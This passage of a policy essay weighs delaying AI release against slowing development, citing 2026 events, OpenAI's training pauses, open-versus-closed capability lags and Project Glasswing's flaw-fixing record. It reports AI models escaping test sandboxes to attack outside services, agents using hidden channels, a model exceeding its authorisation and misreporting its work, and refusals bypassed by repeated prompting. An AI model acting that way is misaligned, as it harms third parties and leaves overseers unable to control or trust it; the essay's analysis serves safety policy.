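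That guess seems right about public awareness but too pessimistic about software repair, since a few dozen organisations maintain much of the software everyone else depends on. A frank public description of the internal models would narrow the knowledge gap, but it wouldn't spread power. Many people would also see a company's claims about a product they can't try as advertising.

The post's main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic began using the first version internally on February 24, six weeks before announcing the model. The author would have released it soon after training, because it did not seem to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But that standard leaves out lesser harms, such as an attack that shuts down several hospitals. Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders time to prevent attacks of that kind.

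The author concedes that holding back the first future models that could help somebody cause a catastrophe would probably reduce the danger for weeks or months. The effect over one to five years is unclear, because public use reveals what models can do and lets more defenders prepare. In the longer run, the author thinks delay is probably harmful, especially if the greatest dangers come from technologies that later AIs invent, because preparing for those depends on how well society has coped with AI in general. The author also accepts that the best protection against misuse might be to keep public models well behind for years, so that defenders always have better tools. This would be very expensive, and if public models then caught up suddenly, society would be less prepared than if it had seen them improve gradually.

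The author also concedes that rivals can use a released model in their own research or train new models on its outputs, so release speeds up other developers and shortens the leader's lead. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback and guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Developers might also block the use of their models for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. The recommendation depends heavily on the guess that the benefits are greater, because quick release would defeat its own purpose if it sped up the research that the author wants to slow.

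The post goes further for models that can nearly automate AI research, proposing that developers release them to the public before using them for that research, which reverses the usual order. Internal use might help a developer find out whether a model is aligned, but the author would rather developers learned this in a setting with less at stake.

### Secret development and the law

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, had already warned against training AGI in secret. In its scenario *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the AI's rapid self-improvement, while public models lag months behind. This is partly why nobody acts effectively. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly observes that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, where a misaligned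 system could work on its successors or a small group could gain power undetected.

The primer also discusses whether laws that regulate the "deployment" of AI cover a company's own use. A law that applies when a product goes on the market may not cover a model used only inside the company. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* describes the first wave of AI policy, including the European Union's AI Act, as an attempt to ensure that products are not dangerous before wide deployment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model to the public, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from 2027. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that such duties postpone release while research inside the company continues. It raises the same objection to proposals to hold developers liable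 for substantial harm, arguing that internal use does not cause direct harm.

Events soon undermined the complaint about liability. In 2026, models that OpenAI and other companies were still testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes one case, which affected Hugging Face and four other services. A later release date would not have protected the victims. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI had used only internally, so people can be harmed by a system they have never been offered.

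The attacks are weaker evidence for slowing all AI development. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they escaped through a software vulnerability. Better-sealed test environments might have prevented the damage without slowing research.

### The calls for a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei was still asking mainly for checks on models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, and Amodei adopted the phrase in September.

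In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

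Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

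An Anthropic co-founder thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Slowing down then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time for alignment, more careful operations, better testing, and research into what happens inside the models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

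This is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, except that the learning doesn't require a public release. Researchers can look for deception in a model that only they can use, although they will learn less about what happens when millions of people rely on it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) would delay deployment instead of development. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He takes a person-affecting view, which focuses on the interests of particular people instead of the number of people who might one day exist. On this view, a long delay is bad because people alive now may die before AI can help them. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This works only if the finished system does little harm during the pause, an assumption that *Beware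 delaying public deployment* rejects. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his proposal into an outline for legislation. He rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The laws would also pace progress in general and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without meaningful limits from people.

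### The pauses at OpenAI

By then, OpenAI had paused parts of its own work several times. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when its attempts produce the results its developer wants.

| Start in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | A service used in training, and research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Work resumed piece by piece under tighter controls |
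| Summer, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| By August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the time of the announcement |
| September 20 | Training and internal use of frontier models | Resumed on October 1 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the summer pauses: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve. It used the pauses to isolate its research systems and to monitor what models do during training. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so such safeguards continue to require computing power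 long after a pause ends.

The September pause began when a model in training found a way out of an "offline world", a stored copy of the web that OpenAI had built so that models could practise browsing safely. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the next 11 days. The company had teams of its best hacking models look for other ways out, and they found previously unknown software flaws and hidden channels that agents could use to communicate. OpenAI repaired what it could and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

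These were real pauses in development, and they led to repairs that a delayed release would not have, but they were short. The two-week pause and the September one add up to about 25 days, compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes for, and OpenAI says some research continued throughout the summer. Finding a hole in a network can take days, but working out why a model tries to get through it is a research problem with no known timetable.

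OpenAI also held back a finished model. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg (2026). On November 17 the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, making it available immediately to ChatGPT subscribers and programmers.

The shelving made the public wait for a better Astra, but it did not stop OpenAI from building one. Whether it widened the gap between the models available to employees and those available to the public depends on what employees were using in the meantime. The fault would also have mattered inside the company, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do a lot of damage if it has access to research systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, describes separate stages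 for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. This puts a check roughly where *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends one, although OpenAI runs it. For everyday work, the gap seems to have been small, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions that many employees use Sol, the cheaper of the two models on sale, as their default.

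### Rivals, verification and release as a first step

A company can delay its own release, but it can't slow the whole field by itself. A company three months ahead of its rivals can stop work for up to three months without losing first place. After that, another company determines how fast the best models improve. The leader may still benefit from a longer pause if its own models are the main danger, as OpenAI's were for Hugging Face, but solving the wider problem Amodei describes would require an agreement.

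Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal, but several others who would have to agree have shown little interest. Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a response to Chinese competition and compared it to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Still, it accepted that the United States and China should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

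American critics also doubt that the companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated competition is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing down would suit a company that is already ahead. That interest, like the commercial interests behind open models, is a reason to let someone else decide, as Amodei's November outline partly does, but not to reject slowing down.

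An agreement would also be hard to check. Model releases are public, but training runs happen in guarded buildings and look much like any other heavy use of computers. Embedded evaluators could report on training runs at companies that admit them, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for verification, though he acknowledges that checking authoritarian countries would be much harder. A speed limit on self-improvement also needs something to measure. A regulator could, for example, count how often people have to help the AI with its research, but a company could keep that number high by having staff approve work they barely read.

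Slowing development postpones a technology's safe uses along with its dangerous ones. Lehr and Restrepo's study of displaced workers found a case for slower use but not for slower invention. But their model covers only lost wages, not the possibility that a technology could attack people during testing.

Delaying release might also help to slow development later. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this very possible, and asks people who support delay for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence that it can happen. In August, OpenAI paused a significant number of internal Astra jobs until they met stricter security standards, because Astra's hacking ability had a possible "critical" rating under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A developer that has to prove a model safe before selling it also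 has a reason to find faults during training, when they may be easier to correct.

A company that gets most of its advantage from using its models internally could accept a long wait before each release and keep improving the models in the meantime. Rules that delay public access are therefore more likely to slow development if they also require approval before a company's own staff can use a new model for AI research.

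## How long a head start lasts when software can be copied

By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, other groups had already rebuilt it. Critics of staged release have argued ever since that a developer gains nothing by holding back a capability that someone else will soon offer. A head start is the time between the first holder's access to a capability and its wide availability from any source. Critics are right that a head start in software eventually ends, but a two-week lead calls for very different policies than a one-year lead. Several groups have now tried to measure how long head starts last.

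### How a capability gets out

The quickest way for others to catch up is to copy the model's weights. Anyone can do this the day a developer publishes them, and a thief could do it earlier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may try to break into the companies that train the most capable models. Limiting who can use a model at first does little to prevent theft, because the weights are on the developer's servers however many people may use the model.

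A rival can also build an equivalent model from scratch if it has skilled staff, a lot of computing power and some idea of how the leader did it. Developers have made that knowledge harder to get. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mostly through leaks, employees who change companies and independent discovery. This secrecy probably slows rivals more than a restricted release stage does.

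Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The copier has to put many questions to the original model but doesn't need access to its weights. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested it might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The suggestion is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI was seeing attempts to distil its models in November.

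Each year, falling costs also let more people train an equivalent model. Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing power for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as

p = f_a( f_h(i) )

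where i is the money spent on computing power for training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. The operations that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given accuracy in image recognition about every nine months. Together these rates would divide the cost of a given result by about 3.6 each year. That brings it down to a tenth in a little under two years, which happens to agree with Mosaic's claim. Language models may well improve at a different rate from image recognition, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

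The same improvements that now let a small company match last year's best performance also let the company with the largest budget reach a new high. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of a few large developers and spread afterwards. The leaders lose this advantage only where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost no room to stay ahead.

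| Route | What the copier needs | Effect of a restricted stage on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading | Published weights | Blocks it until the developer publishes them |
| Theft | A way into the developer's machines | Very little |
| Rebuilding | Staff, computing power, know-how | None |
| Distillation | A large number of the model's answers | Makes it much harder |
| Falling cost | Time | None |

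A restricted stage protects against distillation more than against other forms of copying, but that protection weakens on the day the model becomes generally available. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were both generally available when Graphistry raised its suspicion. Anthropic can watch the few dozen organisations that use Claude Mythos Preview far more closely than OpenAI can watch every customer of GPT-5.5.

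### What the measurements show

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared the models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

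That figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore count as level with a closed one that is probably better. If the open model's best-estimate score must be higher, the average lag grows to six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average at three months for the period since January 2023.

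A general index may not show how fast a particular danger spreads, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the results as of July 2026. The 70 short tasks ranged from ones that a data analyst with little security knowledge could solve to ones that usually take an expert with more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. Another, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was five months behind.

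AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. One exercise, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and a model with enough hacking skill may still stall because it can't plan over a long task. The networks also have no one defending them.

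AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models and behind some already released to the public, such as Opus 4.8. In tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models, which would mean a lag of perhaps two months. The two government institutes' results are more convincing, because a model can match the leaders on one company's benchmark and still fall well short on a broader set of tasks.

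Other groups have measured somewhat longer cyber lags than AISI's four months. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on 291 tasks, which it ranked by how long they take a person. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. These groups used different tests, so the numbers don't show that the gap widened again between July and October.

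| Test | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, generous rule | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General index, strict rule | Best available, January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| 291 cyber tasks ranked by length | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
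| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks of various skills | Best available, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks of various skills | Best available, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows come from an analysis posted on an internet forum. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open model passing the same score. Open models were much further behind on benchmarks whose questions are not public. The most likely reason is that their developers train towards the public tests, or fail to remove the answers from the training data. Some of the difference may also arise because testers often run open models through outside companies, to keep private questions away from the developer, and those companies may run the models badly. Epoch AI also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and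 that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. On unfamiliar real work, the lag could well be closer to eight months than to four.

But the lag may be shorter, because open models are cheap and a user can partly make up for a model's lack of skill by letting it work for longer. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens (pieces of text), and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could pay for many more attempts with an open model. Extra work doesn't always make up for less skill, though. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the network attack and then got stuck.

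All of these estimates also give the age of the closed models that the best open models now match, but a developer deciding on a restricted stage needs to know how long open models will take to match the model it has just built. Epoch AI's scores allow a very rough forecast. The best open model was 8 points behind on average, and open models gained about 5 points between DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in April 2026. At that pace, open models would take about seven months to gain 8 points.

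After someone publishes a model's weights, its capabilities still take time to spread because the best open models need expensive hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Mythos Preview and its rivals

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. AISI says the two models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. On that evidence, OpenAI released a comparable model 16 days after Anthropic announced one it thought too dangerous for general release.

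Calling GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview needs some qualification. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of a June analysis by Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits (working attacks on a known flaw) and about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at discovering new flaws, because the members of Project Glasswing had also spent far more on looking for them.

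Open models are further behind. A lag of six to seven months behind the closed frontier would put them at the level of Mythos Preview between early October and early November. But they may take longer to match a model that was well ahead of its time. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend and open models keep to the older trend, they would need 13 or 14 months to match its skill with exploits. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat April's jumps.

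Results for GLM-5.3 are also mixed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that by mid-August the model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That score was higher than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, a public model from the same family as Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 was still behind both on ExploitBench, which tests exploit development. So open models may have caught up on one skill within about four months while remaining behind on another.

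Whether Anthropic's head start lasted 16 days or half a year therefore depends on who wants the capability and whether the rival's safeguards work. An honest security team could buy access to GPT-5.5 in April and use it for whatever OpenAI allowed. A criminal could buy access too, but would have to get past OpenAI's filters or pass as a legitimate customer to use the capability. If the safeguards work, the criminal has to wait for a model with open weights, whose safety controls anyone can remove. If they fail, the head start ended on April 23, and Anthropic's longer restriction mainly inconvenienced honest users.

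Safeguards stop most plain requests. When OpenAI gave a set of advanced cyber requests to two versions of GPT-5.6, the restricted-access version completed 95% of them and the standard version completed 1.5%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). A 1.5% success rate would still be useful to a patient attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 46 attempts would give a 50% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts are probably not independent, and OpenAI can notice the pattern and close the account. An attacker running an open-weight model has no account that the developer could close. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, AISI repeated the request a few times until the model complied.

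### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2

OpenAI may have ended one of its own head starts even faster. It gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on November 5, then put GPT-6.2 on general sale on November 17. PYMNTS, a news site about payments, reported that GPT-6.2's cyber capabilities were comparable to the restricted model's, and told banks to assume that attackers now had the same tools as their security staff. If the two models are comparable, which is unconfirmed, the restricted stage gave defenders a lead of 12 days.

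OpenAI's account of the earlier GPT-6 Astra makes it plausible, at least for the underlying ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra, released in September, had already reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version of Astra with further training for authorised security research.

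The two were also fairly close in tests. On ExploitGym, which measures how often a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, Astra 42.4% and the older GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. By these figures, which are OpenAI's own, the restricted model was only about six points ahead of one that OpenAI had been selling for two months, and an improvement of similar size would have been enough for GPT-6.2 to draw level.

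But customers of the general model couldn't use all of this ability. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch the public version of Astra helped with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for weaknesses, but refused to create exploits. So even if PYMNTS is right about what GPT-6.2 can do, it could be wrong about what an attacker can get from it. OpenAI's restricted stage largely limits who has permission to use the ability, and its value to defenders depends on whether the filters on the general product work.

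### Does copying defeat the case for slowing?

People often say that it is pointless for one developer to slow down because somebody else will build or copy the same thing. That is true of a capability that several rivals are about to reach by themselves, and slowing down can even do harm, because it uses up the lead that a restricted release depends on. Suppose a careful company is four months ahead of developers who will publish their weights. If it releases only to vetted defenders for those four months, the defenders get a four-month head start. If it instead delays training by three months while everyone else carries on, the defenders get one month.

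The argument is weaker if the followers depend on the leader. A company that distils other people's models can't copy one that doesn't exist yet, so a delay by the leader would delay its followers too. Epoch AI's data give some reason to think followers do more than wait for costs to fall. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing power, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. At the rate Pilz and colleagues give for image recognition, better algorithms would have cut the computing power needed by only about a third in that time. Distillation could explain the rest, but so could faster progress in training language models, or training aimed at the tests. Until someone establishes how much followers depend on the leader's models, nobody can say how much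 a single company's pause would slow the field.

Copying can also be a reason to wait, because it makes a release hard to reverse. In the ten-year example used earlier to value a trial, staging was worthwhile only when a wide release was hard to undo. AISI describes the release of open weights as a persistent and irreversible risk when a model has dangerous capabilities. A developer that controls the only copy should therefore be more patient with software than with a product it can recall. Z.ai seems to have acted on this. It normally publishes its weights, but it first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI was counting GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model.

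In the example, releasing to everyone at once is worth 50 units if nobody can undo the release, while a one-year trial that reveals whether the technology is good is worth 81.5. Now suppose that a copy spreads after the first year whatever the trial shows. The developer can still withdraw a bad technology, but people will use the copy. The trial year is worth 0.5 and the other nine years are worth 5 each, for a total of 45.5, so staging is now slightly worse than immediate release.

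This result requires a very high chance of copying. If the chance of a copy is q, the trial is worth 81.5 − 36q, which is more than 50 as long as q is below 87.5%. The measured lags suggest that the chance of a copy within a year is higher than 87.5% for an ordinary language model. A shorter trial wouldn't solve the problem. If a one-month trial ends with bad news, the developer can withdraw the model, but the equivalent open model still arrives a few months later.

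When copying is nearly certain, the value of a restricted stage has to come from preparation. Suppose people use the first year to protect themselves, which reduces the harm a bad technology does each year from 40 units to 10. Each later year is then worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = 8 units instead of 5.

| Plan, if a copy will spread after the first year | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
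| Immediate release, nobody prepares | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Trial, nobody prepares | 0.5 | 45 | 45.5 |
| Trial, people prepare | 0.5 | 72 | 72.5 |
| Immediate release, people prepare just as well | 5 | 72 | 77 |

Staging is much better than immediate release if people prepare only because of it, and slightly worse if they would have prepared anyway. Preparation is worth 27 units and the trial loses 4.5, so staging is better if it raises the chance of preparation by more than about 17 percentage points. It isn't obvious that staging does this, because although a restricted stage gives a few defenders time to work before attackers have the same tools, a public release may alarm many more people into acting. The example also leaves out possible attacks in the first weeks after a release, before anyone has prepared, and including them would favour staging.

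A more careful form of the objection is that slowing down works only if several developers agree to it, and the record of 2026 supports this. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have prevented a rival from following Mythos Preview within 16 days, but it would not have bound Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Similarly, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones.

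Falling costs also limit how long any agreement can work. Pilz and colleagues think that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", because so few companies can afford to reach a new capability first. At the rates given above, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $28 million a year later and $8 million after two years. An agreement that needs a handful of signatures today might need dozens by then. A temporary agreement could still be worth having if it allows a few years of research or preparation.

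### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread and does not think governments should rely on containing them forever. She argues that society should use the "adaptation buffer" to prepare, meaning the time between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available.

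Pilz and colleagues say that the success of society's defences depends on the "critical period" between a large developer discovering a harmful capability and that capability reaching malicious or irresponsible people. They want governments to set up ways for developers to share information during that period, and to require developers to assess how far and how fast a new capability is likely to spread. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

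A restricted stage can still be useful when software can be copied, but only for a limited time. If open models will match a capability in about six months, a two-year restriction will mostly keep the model from honest users after criminals have something equivalent. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon lasted 13 days, about a tenth of even a four-month head start, and the companies' own schedules ended them long before copying would have made them ineffective.

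Developers can also lengthen the buffer without delaying anything by telling defenders earlier. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. If it had warned software maintainers on the first day, they would have had six more weeks, though the warning might also have encouraged rivals to hurry.

The value of a buffer depends on how long preparation takes. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks, but a published repair can itself help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Mozilla's published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. For a flaw like this, the time that matters is the gap between publishing a fix and installing it. The Next Web quotes a critic of open release who says that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics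 in a week.

Better tools may not be enough in other fields, however long the buffer. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one might not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker model. They want governments to watch for early signs of capabilities that favour the attacker this strongly, and to prepare ways to restrict their spread.

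## Whether the time gained is used

In the ten-year example, nearly all the value of a restricted stage came from people using the first year to protect themselves. The best evidence on whether people actually do this comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, because both Anthropic and its critics have published counts of what happened to the software flaws it uncovered.

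### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to damage into five steps: someone develops the capability, other people get access to it, one of them uses it harmfully, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. A restricted stage acts on the second step. Adaptation takes the technology and its spread as given and acts on the last three, just as a sea wall reduces the damage from climate change without reducing emissions.

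Bernardi and colleagues describe three kinds of adaptation: avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping that someone will give away a password. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which is avoidance. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and by limiting how many people can open sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that whatever the criminal steals is less useful to a buyer, which is a remedy. For an attack on a whole city, remedies include backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

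Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, but they don't assume people will use the time. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely known. Glasswing is a test of one form of defence, repairing software before attackers can exploit its flaws.

### What the partners did

About 50 organisations had access at the start, and most of them used the model to search their own code. After a month, Anthropic reported that the organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

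In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. The company also promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. In August it began offering customers code scans by a newer model, Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that customers receive the results but not direct access to the model, and that Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security.

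Mozilla is the clearest example of an organisation using its head start well. It owns the code, employs people who can repair it, and can send the repaired version straight to users. Most partners have published much less about their repairs. Anthropic defends this by citing the industry's usual practice of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch (a software repair) comes out, so that users can update first. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to take most of the partners' results on trust.

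### From found to fixed

The public record is much better for open-source software, which anyone may use and change and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. It normally passes a possible flaw to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The project's maintainers then have to write and publish a patch. Some maintainers ask for all the findings at once, and Anthropic sends them unchecked.

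The table covers flaws of all severities. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
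| Reported to maintainers, checked or unchecked | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By far the biggest drop comes before any maintainer hears about a flaw. By November the outside firms had reviewed about one in six of the candidates. Even confirmed flaws could wait a long time to be reported. There were 6,009 confirmed findings, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through outside review. Duplicates account for some of the difference, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet had the capacity to report many of the confirmed bugs.

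The number of flaws drops sharply again between report and repair. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons: many reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who repair open-source software already had too much work.

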